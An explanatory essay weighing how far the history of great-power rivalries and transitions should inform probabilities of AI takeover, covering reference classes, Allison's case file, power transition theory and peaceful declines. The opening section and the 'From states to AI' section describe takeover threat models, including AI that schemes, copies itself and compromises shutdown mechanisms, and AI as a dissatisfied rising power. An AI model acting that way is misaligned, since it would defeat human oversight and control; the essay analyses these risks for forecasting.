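# How much the history of great-power transitions should inform forecasts of AI takeover

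## AI takeover, power transitions and base rates

AI takeover is the possibility that AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. It has never happened, so anyone estimating its probability has to rely on indirect evidence. One source is the history of great powers, in which rising states have repeatedly challenged the leading state of their day. The *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, from a project at Harvard's Belfer Center associated with the political scientist Graham Allison, lists sixteen such rivalries over the past five hundred years, twelve of which ended in war.

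Twelve wars in sixteen cases is a rate of 75%. Even a forecaster who accepts that figure, and accepts that advanced AI is a rising power of some kind, cannot derive a probability of AI takeover from it alone. The figure is a frequency of wars between states, and getting from it to a probability of AI takeover requires several further steps, each of which needs its own defence.

### Takeover and transition

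Some AI takeover scenarios involve a sudden seizure of power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes AI systems that can outsmart humans and whose goals conflict with human interests. By the time people discover that a system is scheming, it might already have copied itself widely and compromised the mechanisms for shutting it down.

Control could also pass to AI without force. A government might hand one decision after another to automated systems because they are cheaper and more reliable, then find that it can no longer take those decisions back. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that humans could lose their influence this way "without any coordinated power-seeking" by AI. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on their paper, quotes that passage with approval. Even if each step is voluntary, the outcome becomes a takeover when people want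 control back and cannot get it.

Some writers use the term more narrowly. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales reserves it for AI systems that actively seize power, and distinguishes three kinds of loss that humans might suffer as a result. Under "domination", AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Under "incapacitation", people can no longer build good lives for themselves, for instance because they lack food or shelter. Under "disenfranchisement", which is closest to takeover in the broad sense, humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Disenfranchisement need not involve hardship. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes humans who remain numerous and prosperous after losing any say in where civilisation is going. That paper counts the loss as permanent only if people have no realistic means of reversing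 it.

"Loss of control" is a related term that covers slightly different cases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies it to AI systems that operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it, whether humans ceded control passively or the systems undermined it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, go further and argue that humans can lose control without AI gaining any. If AI systems disrupted the food supply so badly that nobody could manage it, humans would have lost control of something vital, but this disaster would not be a takeover because no AI would be in charge. Two forecasters who disagree only about the definition can therefore publish very different probabilities.

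In a power transition, a rising power catches up with or overtakes the ruling power. For example, Portugal led Europe in exploration and overseas trade for most of the fifteenth century, until Spain became a serious rival in the 1490s.

### The outside view and the inside view

The case for consulting such history rests on a finding about how people forecast, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman illustrates in *Beware the 'inside view'* with an embarrassing project from the 1970s. He had assembled a team to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of work, each member wrote down how long the team would need to finish a draft. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

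Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had all taken at least seven years. When asked how this team compared, he rated it slightly below average. The team carried on anyway, and the book took another eight years.

The members had taken the inside view, forecasting from the details of their own project, such as the chapters they had already written. Fox's answer gave the outside view, a forecast from the record of similar cases. The similar teams were the reference class, the set of past cases a forecaster treats as comparable. Their 40% failure rate was the base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred within that class.

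A prior is the probability a forecaster holds before considering a particular piece of evidence. Someone who knew only Fox's figures might have started with a 40% chance of failure, and would have raised it somewhat on hearing that this team was a little weaker than most. Kahneman recommends starting with the base rate in this way and then adjusting it for the particulars of the case.

Kahneman and Dan Lovallo wrote in their 1993 paper *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique, as the textbook team did, and to neglect the statistics of the past. This counts somewhat against dismissing all precedent on the ground that AI is new.

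But Kahneman says the outside view indicates roughly where the answer lies provided the reference class is "properly chosen", and he calls the accuracy of Fox's forecast a fluke. Fox could also choose a class easily, because the other teams had been doing the same job. Forecasters of AI takeover have no comparable list of cases, since no earlier society is known to have built machines more capable than itself.

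### The reference class problem

Philosophers have long worried about that condition. John Venn, a nineteenth-century English logician, imagined an Englishman named John Smith who has tuberculosis and is deciding whether to move to Madeira. Suppose that nine in ten English people suffer from living there, while nine in ten people with tuberculosis benefit. Both figures can be true, and Smith belongs to both groups, but the figures give no reason to prefer one group to the other. Venn thought that in practice people would go by the state of Smith's lungs and ignore his birthplace, which is sensible but relies on medical knowledge that neither figure contains.

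Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) takes an example from the earlier literature in which this rule fails. At a rodeo, 99% of the crowd sneaked in without paying, but only 10% of the former Boy Scouts and about a third of the Canadians did. Alfred is a Canadian former Boy Scout. The narrowest class that fits him contains only him, so there are no statistics for it. The next narrowest classes are former Boy Scouts and Canadians. Neither contains the other, so the rule doesn't determine which figure to use.

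Hájek (2023), in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, objects to solving the reference class problem by using all the relevant evidence at once, because it is unclear which evidence is relevant without appealing to the probabilities the forecaster is trying to find. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem arises both for accounts that treat probability as a frequency and for their rivals, including those that treat it as a degree of belief.

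Insurers can tolerate this problem because they make many predictions, and Roth and Tolbert explain why making many predictions helps. Suppose two statistical models fit the past equally well but disagree about a large group of customers. The insurer can count the outcomes for that group and correct whichever model was further off. With enough customers, two equally well-supported models cannot keep disagreeing about a large share of them. A single prediction provides no such group to count, so the problem remains.

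A forecast of AI takeover is a single prediction, and forecasters could base it on many different reference classes. Great-power rivalries are one option. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) instead compares a sudden AI takeover to the coup of September 1973 in Chile, in which the military overthrew an elected government and ended 46 years of democratic rule. The coup resembles an AI takeover in ways that a war between states does not, such as its secrecy, its speed and its origin inside the system. But it is a single case, chosen because it succeeded, so it can't provide a base rate. Chile also returned to elected government in 1990, so the coup is a weak precedent for a permanent loss of control.

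The reference classes may well give different base rates, and no statistical rule determines which one to use. A forecaster has to argue that one resemblance matters more than another, as Venn did with the lungs. For AI, that argument draws on beliefs about how AI systems behave and how they might gain power, so the outside view includes some of the inside view before anyone has counted a case.

### War and displacement

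A forecaster who settles on great-power rivalries as the reference class still has to decide whether to count the cases where the two powers fought or the cases where the ruling power lost its leading position. There have been rivalries with both outcomes, with either one alone, and with neither.

| | Ruling power displaced | Ruling power not displaced |
|---|---|---|
| **War** | France and the Hapsburgs, 1519–59 | Dutch Republic and England, 1652–74 |
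| **No war** | Portugal and Spain, 1490s | United States and Soviet Union, Cold War |

France began the sixteenth century as the leading land power in western Europe, fought the Hapsburgs on and off for forty years, and then faced a century of Hapsburg supremacy. By the Belfer Center's account, the Dutch Republic kept its dominance at sea through several wars with its challenger, England. Spain and Portugal came close to war over Columbus's discoveries, then divided the new lands in the Treaty of Tordesillas of 1494, which gave Spain much the better share of the Americas. The Soviet Union challenged the United States for four decades without overtaking it, and the two never fought each other directly, though they backed opposite sides in many wars.

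The 75% figure gives only the row totals of this grid, twelve cases in the top row and four in the bottom. It doesn't show how the cases divide between the columns, so the number of displacements could be anything from zero to sixteen. The four examples narrow that range to between two and fourteen.

Displacement is much less severe than takeover. A state that falls from first place to second usually goes on governing itself, whereas a takeover would permanently end humanity's ability to decide its own future. None of the four examples comes close to that. France lost its primacy to the Hapsburgs but had regained it by the reign of Louis XIV, and Portugal kept its access to the India trade under the treaty. However, the list includes only great powers, not the weaker societies they conquered outright, so it would be wrong to conclude that the historical rate of takeover is zero.

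Bales argues that one party can gain power without the other losing it, so a forecast that AI systems will become powerful does not by itself imply that humans will lose control. Bales also argues that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI systems, and that the case for expecting such systems is speculative.

A takeover might also involve no war, if people gradually delegated control to AI systems. Reading the 75% as a probability of takeover could make a forecast far too high or, for these peaceful routes, base it on an irrelevant statistic.

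### Three shifts of power

People who discuss AI and the balance of power are often talking about different shifts in power. In an AI takeover, power would shift from humans to AI systems. Power might also shift from states to AI companies, if a firm gained control of technology that its own government depended on and could not match. And it might shift between rival states, such as the United States and China, as one pulls ahead in AI.

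The war record fits the last of these best, because both sides are states. The Belfer Center's case file accompanies Allison's book on whether America and China can avoid war. It is less clear how the record applies to a contest between a company and a state. Whoever won, humans would still be in charge, though perhaps very few of them. Bales sets aside cases in which a group of people uses AI to seize power for itself, treating them as a separate danger from takeover.

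Evidence about how AI behaves in a power shift between states is easy to mistake for evidence about a shift from humans to AI. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put language models in charge of rival states in simulated nuclear crises, some of them between a rising and a declining power. The models behaved much as power transition theory predicts (A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler set out a leading version in 1980). Those playing the rising power escalated faster, and those playing the declining one expressed concern about their credibility. This result bears on how AI might advise a state in a crisis, and hardly at all on whether AI systems would contest power with humans, because the models were playing governments. The scenarios also supplied some of the reasoning. One model gave as its reason for acting boldly that the scenario had described the opportunity as one that might not return.

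The shifts can still drive one another. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that military leaders who compare human operators with faster and possibly cheaper AI systems will replace the humans, because holding back would look irresponsible while rivals press ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), expects AI to enter military systems within a few years because a country that refused would face "complete dominance by adversaries". On this account, a rivalry between states could lead to an AI takeover even if the states never fought. The record of past wars might then help forecasters estimate how dangerous the rivalry would become, but it offers no figures for later steps, such as whether commanders could still overrule the systems they had installed.

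### Four views of the evidence

There are four main views on which evidence should inform forecasts of AI takeover. The first is that forecasters should start with the record of great-power wars, because it shows how often established powers and their challengers have failed to settle a shift in power peacefully. The second gives more weight to transitions without war, which show that rivals can reach a settlement and that a leading power can lose its place without a fight. The third is that great powers are too narrow a class, and that coups, conquests and earlier technologies may resemble AI takeover more closely. The fourth is that no historical class is similar enough to deserve much weight, so forecasts should rest mainly on what AI systems can do, what they tend to do and how well people can control them.

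## The case for using the record of great-power wars

Great powers have been catching up with one another for centuries, and historians have recorded the results in detail. The first view starts from that record, partly because the record is long and partly because Allison and others believe its contests share a cause.

Allison attributes the danger of war to two reactions to a fast shift in power. The rising power feels entitled to more influence than it has, and the ruling power becomes fearful and determined to keep things as they are. He calls this danger the Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian who traced the war between Athens and Sparta in the fifth century BC to the growth of Athens and the fear it caused in Sparta. Misenheimer (2019), in *Thucydides' Other "Traps"*, quotes a further step in the argument, that when two powers are this tense, a third party's act that they could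 normally manage may set off a war neither wanted.

In the summer of 1914, by the Belfer Center's account, Germany faced a Russian army on course to outnumber its own by three to one within three years, and many German leaders wanted to fight before that happened. When an assassin killed an Austrian archduke in Sarajevo, Germany promised Austria-Hungary its full support, and a regional quarrel became a world war. On this reading Germany fought a preventive war, in which a declining power attacks to stop a rival from growing stronger. Germany was declining only relative to Russia, however, and was rising relative to Britain.

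### How the Harvard project built its list

The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* describes how Allison's team compiled its list of cases from existing scholarship. The researchers began with broad histories, including those of Paul Kennedy and A. J. P. Taylor, and with surveys by the political scientists Robert Gilpin and Jack Levy. They noted every contest between a major rising power and a major ruling power identified in these works, then compared each one with the leading specialist accounts. Where historians differed significantly, the team used *The New Cambridge Modern History*, a multi-volume reference work, to settle the matter. This procedure makes it harder to accuse the team of inventing cases to suit its thesis, although any bias in the standard histories would carry over into the list.

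The supposed cause, or independent variable, is a rapid shift in the balance of power between a ruling power and a rival that could displace it. The ruling power's leadership can be regional, like that of the Hapsburgs in sixteenth-century Europe, or limited to one domain, like Britain's control of the seas in the nineteenth century. The outcome, or dependent variable, is war, which the team defines as military conflict that kills at least 1,000 people a year, a threshold taken from the Correlates of War Project, which maintains a standard dataset of wars. The threshold is low for great powers, and the Crimean War and the Second World War both count simply as "war".

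The dataset lists 95 wars between states since 1816, and only six meet the team's criteria. The tally therefore covers a rare kind of contest rather than war in general, and such contests have produced some of the largest wars on record.

The team tried to find every case since 1500 instead of drawing a sample, and argues that this avoids selection bias, in which the way researchers choose cases is related to how the cases turned out. Critics dispute both the choice of cases and the coding. The Belfer Center also concedes that scholars have no agreed measure of national power, so deciding which states were "rising" takes judgement about factors including technology, the competence of governments and even culture. The list has already changed once from an earlier version, quoted by Misenheimer, in which Allison counted eleven wars in fifteen cases (73%).

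### The sixteen cases and who won

The case file codes whether each rivalry led to war, but not who won. A forecaster of AI takeover needs both, because a challenger that fights and loses has not taken over. The last column of the table below adds the winners, based on the standard histories that the file summarises.

| Period | Ruling power | Rising power | Coded outcome | Did the rising power win the war? |
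|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 15th century | Portugal | Spain | No war | – |
| First half of 16th century | France | Hapsburgs | War | Yes |
| 16th and 17th centuries | Hapsburgs | Ottoman Empire | War | Doubtful |
| First half of 17th century | Hapsburgs | Sweden | War | Yes |
| Mid-to-late 17th century | Dutch Republic | England | War | Doubtful |
| Late 17th to mid-18th centuries | France | Great Britain | War | Yes |
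| Late 18th and early 19th centuries | United Kingdom | France | War | No |
| Mid-19th century | France (land), United Kingdom (sea) | Russia | War | No |
| Mid-19th century | France | Germany | War | Yes |
| Late 19th and early 20th centuries | China and Russia | Japan | War | Yes |
| Early 20th century | United Kingdom | United States | No war | – |
| Early 20th century | United Kingdom, with France and Russia | Germany | War | No |
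| Mid-20th century | Soviet Union, France and United Kingdom | Germany | War | No |
| Mid-20th century | United States | Japan | War | No |
| 1940s–1980s | United States | Soviet Union | No war | – |
| 1990s–present | United Kingdom and France | Germany | No war | – |

The rising power won five of the twelve wars and lost five. Whether it won the other two depends on what counts as winning. The Ottomans forced the Hapsburgs into a humiliating truce in 1547 and held much of Hungary for generations, but had lost most of it by 1699. England gained New York and a much larger navy from its wars with the Dutch, but did not end Dutch supremacy at sea.

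A rising power therefore fought and won in five of the sixteen cases, or seven if both doubtful wars count as victories. That is 31% to 44%, well below the 75% people usually quote. Someone who thinks an AI takeover would resemble a successful challenge by force should start from this range.

The wars also suggest that the result depended heavily on whether the challenger faced a coalition. All five challengers that clearly lost were fighting one. Britain paid for much of the continental resistance to Napoleon, and it joined France and the Ottoman Empire against Russia in the Crimea. Prussia and Japan, by contrast, beat opponents who had no great-power ally fighting beside them. The pattern has exceptions, such as the Hapsburgs' victory over a French alliance that included the Ottomans and, for a time, the pope. Still, if the record carries over to AI at all, it implies that a challenger's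 chances depend heavily on whether those it threatens act together.

### Power transition theory

The sixteen cases cannot show that a shift in power makes war more likely, because every case involves such a shift. A researcher would have to compare them with rivalries in which the balance of power did not change. *The War Ledger* (Organski and Kugler, 1980) made that comparison and offered a fuller theory of why shifts might be dangerous.

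Organski and Kugler argue that parity, or rough equality of strength between states, is dangerous and that a large gap keeps the peace. They also expect the weaker side to start the war. Their theory reverses the older balance-of-power theory, which held that states are safest when their strength is roughly equal. On that view, a state that pulls well ahead will attack its weaker neighbours, so the others form alliances to restore the balance.

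They picture the international system as a pyramid. The dominant nation is at the top. It set up the existing order with its supporters and receives most of the benefits. The other great powers are just below. Some of these grew strong only after the order was in place, so they had no part in designing it, and the established powers offer them only a small share of the benefits. Such a country may be dissatisfied for a long time without being able to do much about it. If it is still dissatisfied when its strength approaches the leader's, it also has a realistic chance of winning.

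War is most likely around the time a dissatisfied challenger catches up with the dominant nation and starts to pass it. A satisfied country could reach parity without fighting, since it would gain little by overturning an order that already suits it.

The theory also explains why a ruling power struggles to stop the process. In Organski and Kugler's account, national power comes mainly from development at home, meaning population size, economic productivity, and the government's ability to raise money and people. Alliances matter less than balance-of-power theorists supposed. A ruling power can break up a hostile alliance through diplomacy, but it has few peaceful ways to stop another country's economy from growing.

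### The test in *The War Ledger*

For their test, Organski and Kugler divided the years from 1860 to 1975 into periods of about two decades. They measured power by gross national product and treated two countries as equal if the weaker had at least 80% of the stronger one's output. For each pair of leading contenders in each period, they recorded whether the two were equal, whether one was overtaking the other, and whether they fought a major war.

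| Balance between the two contenders | Observations | Major wars |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 4 | 0 |
| Equal, neither overtaking | 6 | 0 |
| Equal, one overtaking | 10 | 5 |

All five wars fell in the last row, among equal pairs in which one power overtook the other. The six equal pairs without an overtaking stayed at peace, and so did half of the pairs with one.

This is better evidence that a shift in power raises the risk of war than the sixteen-case tally is, because it includes a comparison group. It also puts the rate of war during transitions at 50% instead of 75%. However, twenty observations are very few, and they are not independent, because a single world war could count for more than one pair of countries. The five entries in the last column therefore represent fewer than five separate tests.

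A later chapter of the book weakens the link between losing a war and losing control. Organski and Kugler followed countries after major wars and found that in less than two decades the losers reached roughly the position they would have held without the war, a recovery they called the phoenix factor. An AI takeover would by definition be lasting, so even a forecaster who trusts the war record needs other evidence to estimate the chance that a defeat becomes permanent.

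### Counts from the National Defense University

Lynch and Hoffman (2020) review great-power transitions in *Past Eras of Great Power Competition*, published by the National Defense University, which trains senior American officers and officials. They conclude that three-quarters of those transitions led to or included a destructive war between great powers.

The case draws on three bodies of research. The first is Allison's tally, and the second is a volume edited by the military historian James Lacey, which covers rivalries from the classical world to the Cold War. Thirteen of the fifteen transitions in that volume (87%) involved a major direct clash. The third is the Correlates of War data, from which Lynch and Hoffman report that more than half of all wars since 1815 were between enduring great-power rivals. This figure is a share of wars, not of rivalries, so it doesn't measure how often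 a rivalry ends in war.

Lynch and Hoffman then examine four rivalries in detail: Britain against France, Britain against Germany, Britain against the United States, and the United States against Japan. Three led to war, again 75%. But they chose the four for their resemblance to the world of 2020, and all four are also on Allison's list. So are Lacey's two peaceful cases, the Cold War and Britain's accommodation of the United States. The agreement among these counts shows that several scholars read modern history in much the same way, but it adds far less evidence than three separate samples would.

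Lynch and Hoffman say that war is not "foreordained" in any given transition, and name several things that can prevent it, including skilled statesmanship, shared political values, trade and fear of nuclear weapons. Misenheimer, writing for the National War College, is more sceptical and concludes that the Thucydides Trap fails as a tool for prediction. Wars usually begin when leaders consider their options and choose to fight, and Allison's list includes no analysis of how they made that choice in each case.

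### From states to AI

One argument for applying the record to AI is that its cases vary so widely. The twelve wars involved hereditary monarchies, a merchant republic, revolutionary France, Nazi Germany and imperial Japan. Catholics fought Protestants in some and Muslims in others. The weapons ranged from pikes to aircraft carriers. If war followed a shift in power under such different conditions, the cause may be the structure of the situation rather than the character of the parties. A new kind of party, such as an AI, might then face similar dangers in the same situation.

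Organski and Kugler's theory makes the extension to AI easier because its main variables are not tied to any nationality or form of government. If AI systems came to pursue their own goals and their capabilities grew faster than those of governments, they would in several respects look a lot like the dissatisfied latecomers in the pyramid. They would have become powerful after humans had set up the existing order and divided its benefits, and they would have had no say in either. Their strength would come from internal growth, through more computing power and better algorithms, so diplomacy could not easily reverse it. No higher authority could guarantee an agreement between them and humanity.

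This argument also allows for either side to strike first. In the case file, France declared war on Prussia in 1870 to stop Prussia's rise while it still could, and Japan attacked Russia in 1904 as the rising power. Similarly, a conflict with AI could begin with humans trying to shut down systems they expected to lose control of later.

Writers on AI have so far applied the theory mostly to states. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses the Thucydides Trap to explain why governments might race to develop AI. With no world government to protect them, states look after their own security, and one state's gains alarm the others even if it doesn't want to dominate them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also links uneven growth to war, and adds the danger that humanity loses control of AI during such a race. In these accounts, the record of great-power wars is indirectly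 relevant to takeover, through the AI that rivalry might lead governments to build. A direct comparison, which treats AI itself as the rising power, extends the theory further.

One experiment seems to support that step. In every power-transition game of *AI Arms and Influence*, the language models playing states reasoned that they should act before the balance of power shifted against them or the opportunity passed. But this is weak evidence that structure alone is responsible, because the models learned from human writing, which includes a great deal about strategy.

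The cases are also less varied than they first appear. Twelve of the sixteen rivalries took place within Europe or on its edge, and Britain was a party to eight of them. More importantly, every party was a human government with territory to defend and subjects to tax. These governments differed in religion and regime, but much less than any state differs from an AI. Because the pattern held across many kinds of state, it is reasonable to expect it in a new rivalry between states, but no case in the record shows whether it also holds when one party is not a state.

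Two further difficulties follow from the theory itself. First, dissatisfaction is one of its two conditions for war, and an AI system's position in the pyramid would not guarantee that it was dissatisfied. Rising states have generally wanted territory, trade or status. What an AI system wants would depend on how its developers trained it, and it might care about none of these. Second, Lynch and Hoffman note that great-power transitions have taken decades, which gives both sides time to notice the change and become afraid. AI systems might pass from clear inferiority to clear superiority much faster. If parity is the dangerous condition, passing through it quickly could make war less likely but takeover more likely, because humans might have no chance to resist.

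### What Allison claims for the tally

Allison himself agrees that sixteen cases are too few to support claims about laws or regularities. In an appendix to his book *Destined for War*, he responds to this criticism by saying that the project examines a pattern and that he never meant it to yield "iron laws" or material for statistical analysis (quoted in Hanania, *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*).

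Allison drew a stronger conclusion in an article for *The Atlantic* that Hanania also quotes, writing of the United States and China that, "judging by the historical record, war is more likely than not". The book, as quoted in *War with China*, calls such a war "much more likely than most of us are willing to allow". Hanania considers these statements inconsistent with the appendix, and his objection is fair. "More likely than not" is a claim about probability, and the historical record supports it only through the rate at which past rivalries ended in war. The book's claim is easier to defend, because a small set of cases can show that people are too complacent without showing how likely war is.

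The modest claim is more useful for forecasting AI takeover. It gives forecasters a reason to take conflict seriously when a new power rises quickly, and a list of things to watch for, such as fear in the established power and grievance in the challenger. It does not justify using 75%, or even 31%, as a prior.

Allison does not believe that war is inevitable either. In the Carnegie Council's *Graham Allison on "Destined for War"* (2017), an interview about the book, he says he drew twelve "clues for peace" from the cases, and he names nuclear weapons first among the factors that could help America and China avoid a war. Organski and Kugler found instead that nuclear arsenals make less difference than people usually assume, and that states in nuclear confrontations do not behave as deterrence theory predicts. If they are right, the older wars remain a fair guide to rivalries between states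 today. But all twelve wars on Allison's list began before any country had a nuclear weapon, so if he is right, they make war today look more likely than it is. The two later rivalries on the list both stayed short of war, as Allison's view would suggest, but two cases are too few to settle the matter.

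## The case for using peaceful transitions

Most of the rivalries on Allison's list ended in war. The political scientists Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent studied great powers in decline instead of famous rivalries, and found that most of these powers cut their commitments and avoided fighting. Anyone who prefers this evidence would expect a shift of power towards AI to involve less violence than Allison's 75% figure suggests. That is only limited reassurance, because humans could also lose control peacefully.

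### What declining powers do

*Graceful Decline?* (MacDonald and Parent, 2011) compared eighteen cases of "acute relative decline" since 1870. MacDonald and Parent ranked the great powers by economic output and counted a power as declining if it lost a place in the ranking for at least five years. Because this rule selects cases whether or not anyone fought, it reduces the risk that historians remember the transitions that led to war and forget the others.

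MacDonald and Parent report in the Belfer Center's *Resurrecting Retrenchment* that most of the declining powers they studied chose retrenchment, reducing their military and foreign commitments to fit their smaller resources.

| Outcome | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Declining power retrenched | 11 to 15 of 18 | 61–83% |
| War broke out close to the change in rank | 1 to 4 of 18 | 6–22% |
| Power that retrenched regained its old rank | 6 of 15 | 40% |
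| Power that did not retrench regained its old rank | 0 of 3 | 0% |

The war figure counts any war near the change in rank, not just preventive wars. At most four of the declining powers started a preventive war around that time, and perhaps none did. Declining powers were also 26% less likely than the average great power to start a dispute with another state. Over five years they cut their military personnel by 0.8%, while other great powers added 2.1%.

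The recovery figures are weaker evidence than they look. MacDonald and Parent conclude that only states that retrench recover, but they have just three states that did not retrench to compare against. Even if each of those three had the same 40% chance of recovering as the states that retrenched, all three would fail to recover about one time in five.

*Twilight of the Titans*, a 2018 book by MacDonald and Parent, explains why a declining power would choose restraint. They disagree with Robert Gilpin, who thought such a power would be tempted to attack while it was still ahead. They reply that a small decline is not threatening enough to justify the risks of a great-power war. A deep decline usually comes from economic and social weaknesses that a victory abroad would not cure. The rising power also has reasons to hold back, because an early bid for dominance could unite other states against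 it and disrupt the growth its rise depends on.

The book revises the list to sixteen cases among nine great powers. According to Ma Xiangbo's (2020) Chinese-language review, *衰落大国战略收缩的机理*, the book classes a decline as shallow if the country's share of all great-power output falls by less than two percentage points in the five years after it loses its place, moderate if the fall is between two and four points, and deep if it is larger. MacDonald and Parent expected countries in shallow decline to make changes mainly at home, such as trimming the military budget, and countries in deeper decline to reduce their foreign commitments as well. Statistics on military spending, army size, alliances and disputes broadly matched this prediction.

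Britain after 1946 and the Soviet Union after 1987 did not fit the theory. Both were highly belligerent for declining powers, although neither launched a preventive war. Two of the deepest declines, those of Russia in 1903 and France in 1925, also produced less retrenchment than the theory predicted, and both countries later suffered serious failures. Ma Xiangbo objects that the book explains which kind of retrenchment a country will choose much better than why it retrenches instead of fighting.

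### How far the count can be trusted

Defense One's review *What Other Countries' Experience Tells America About Its Decline* points out that Britain is the declining power in six of the sixteen cases and Germany is the rising power in eight. The peaceful record may therefore show mainly that Britain was good at managing decline. The review also argues that losing first place is different from losing any other place, because the leading state sets the rules. Germany might hardly notice a fall from third-largest economy to fifth. If so, war could be rare across all changes of rank but much more common when the leading state loses its place, as humans would in an AI takeover.

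The review essay *Beyond Theoretical Determinism* (2020) makes a related criticism, that the declining powers had little reason to consider preventive war because hardly any of them faced an immediate threat to their survival. The exception is Britain in 1908, which faced a rising Germany. MacDonald and Parent code Britain as retrenching, but the reviewer thinks it should be coded as not retrenching, since its naval budget rose every year until the First World War.

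Output is also an imperfect guide to whether leaders believed their country was declining. Zelikow (2019), in *Decline or Renewal?*, notes that on this measure neither the United States nor China has ever declined, despite the famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward and America's troubles in the 1970s. The measure also misses Germany's fear in 1914 of being overtaken by Russia. Retrenchment after its 1905 defeat by Japan had helped Russia recover so well that it alarmed Berlin, and that alarm helped bring on a much larger war. Zelikow still accepts the main argument, and expects that a list three times as long, based on what leaders believed at the time, would support it.

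A narrower version of the central finding still holds despite these criticisms. States that fall in the ranking without fearing for their survival seldom go to war over their decline. It is much less certain how they behave when they do fear for their survival, and the sixteen cases contain few examples.

### Wars that cause transitions

In *Lost in transition*, Richard Ned Lebow and Benjamin Valentino (2009) question the whole theory that shifts in power lead to war. They find that power transitions are "remarkably rare", that most have been peaceful, and that they seldom result from one economy growing faster than another. They also deny that the international system has usually had a dominant state at the top, as it does in Organski and Kugler's pyramid. In their view, no country has managed for long to run the system for its own benefit at the expense of the other major powers.

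Their most important claim is that transitions more often result from wars than cause them. For example, American output overtook Britain's in the 1870s without a war between the two, but according to a reviewer in Providence (2019), the Second World War finished the British Empire and left the United States as the one true hegemon, or dominant power. A researcher who saw only that a great war and a change of leadership had occurred together might conclude that the change had caused the war.

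Lebow reaches a similar conclusion in *The Past and Future of War*, using a dataset of wars since 1648. Rising and dominant powers fought much more often for standing (status in the eyes of others) than for security or material gain. The two works share an author, so they are not fully independent. Both conflict with *The War Ledger*, which links war to one power overtaking another.

If Lebow and Valentino are right, forecasters should worry more about a war among humans speeding the rise of AI than about the rise of AI provoking a war with humans. The United States entered both world wars late and came out stronger relative to every other power. States at war could similarly transfer authority to AI systems that neither side had thought of as a rival.

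### East Asia before the twentieth century

This evidence comes mainly from Europe and its rivals. In *Beyond Power Transitions*, Ma and Kang look at 1,500 years of East Asian history and find that internal challenges set off almost every regime change before the twentieth century. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Kang gives the Tang, Ming and Qing dynasties as examples, and says that anyone who began studying international relations in Asia would never have come up with power transition theory.

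China, Korea, Japan and Vietnam had established governments that used Chinese writing and borrowed Chinese institutions. Kang argues that this gave them a shared understanding of rank and proper conduct, which they could use to settle disputes. The border that China and Vietnam first negotiated in 1084 still runs in the same place, although the Ming occupied Vietnam for two decades in the fifteenth century. The main exception to the peace came in 1592, when Japan invaded Korea with some 300,000 troops as a first step towards conquering China.

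Kang thinks the Mongol conquest of Song China in 1279 is a poor fit for a classic transition, though it looks more like one. The Song ruled about 50 million people, while the Mongols numbered perhaps one million. Song leaders were preoccupied with regaining northern lands they considered Chinese, and at one point sought the Mongols as allies against the power that held those lands. They recognised the Mongols as the greater threat too late to stop them.

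One of the interviewers, Jordan Schneider, objected that China was so much stronger than its neighbours that they had little choice but to accommodate it, and that places such as Tibet and Xinjiang lost their independence. Kang agreed that the region had one enormous power and many small ones, which means that for most of the period no neighbour was close to overtaking China. The long peace is therefore evidence about what happens without a power transition, and it is what Organski and Kugler would have predicted.

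Ma and Kang's finding about internal collapse may be more useful to a forecaster of AI takeover. AI systems would gain power inside human institutions, so in that respect a dynasty's fall to forces within its own territory is a closer comparison than a war between neighbours. The comparison is not particularly comforting, because rebellions could be as destructive as foreign wars and a dynasty that fell rarely came back.

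### How Britain gave way to the United States

Kori Schake, who wrote a history of the change from British to American leadership, set out to compare several peaceful transfers of dominance but concluded that there had been only one. She described this at a London event recorded in the Henry Jackson Society's *Event Transcript* (2018). In her account, Britain and the United States often came close to fighting, and the peace between them had different causes at different times.

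At first, British strength kept the peace. In 1823 President James Monroe declared the Americas closed to new European colonies, but for about seventy years the United States had to rely on the Royal Navy to enforce this doctrine. In 1845 President James Polk challenged Britain's claim to Oregon, which the two countries held jointly. According to Schake, he backed down when Britain began moving soldiers west and assembling a fleet that could bombard American ports.

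During the American Civil War, Britain had its easiest chance to weaken a future rival, by recognising the breakaway Confederacy. Lord Palmerston's government declined, which Schake attributes partly to its fear that Washington could use Irish and Scottish immigrants in America to stir up unrest in Britain's own territories.

By the 1890s Britain and the United States had grown more alike. Britain had given more of its people the vote, and the United States had become more expansionist. Britain also faced several rising powers at once, and America seemed a safer partner than Germany or Japan. In 1895 the United States demanded that Britain submit its border dispute with Venezuela to arbitration. The prime minister, Lord Salisbury, at first ignored the demand, and Congress then voted unanimously for a policy that risked war. Schake is certain that the United States would have lost such a war,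 yet Britain accepted arbitration. Some 350 members of Parliament had signed an open letter supporting arbitration of Anglo-American disputes.

Britain gave up a good deal over the next three decades:

- **Venezuela.** Britain conceded that the United States had a say in a border dispute between a British colony and a third country, although the arbitrators awarded Britain most of the land in 1899.
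- **The Panama route.** In 1901 Britain surrendered its treaty right to an equal share in control of any canal across Central America.
- **Alaska.** A tribunal drew the boundary with Canada largely as the Americans wanted in 1903, with the British member voting on their side.
- **The seas.** At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, Britain accepted a battle fleet no larger than America's.

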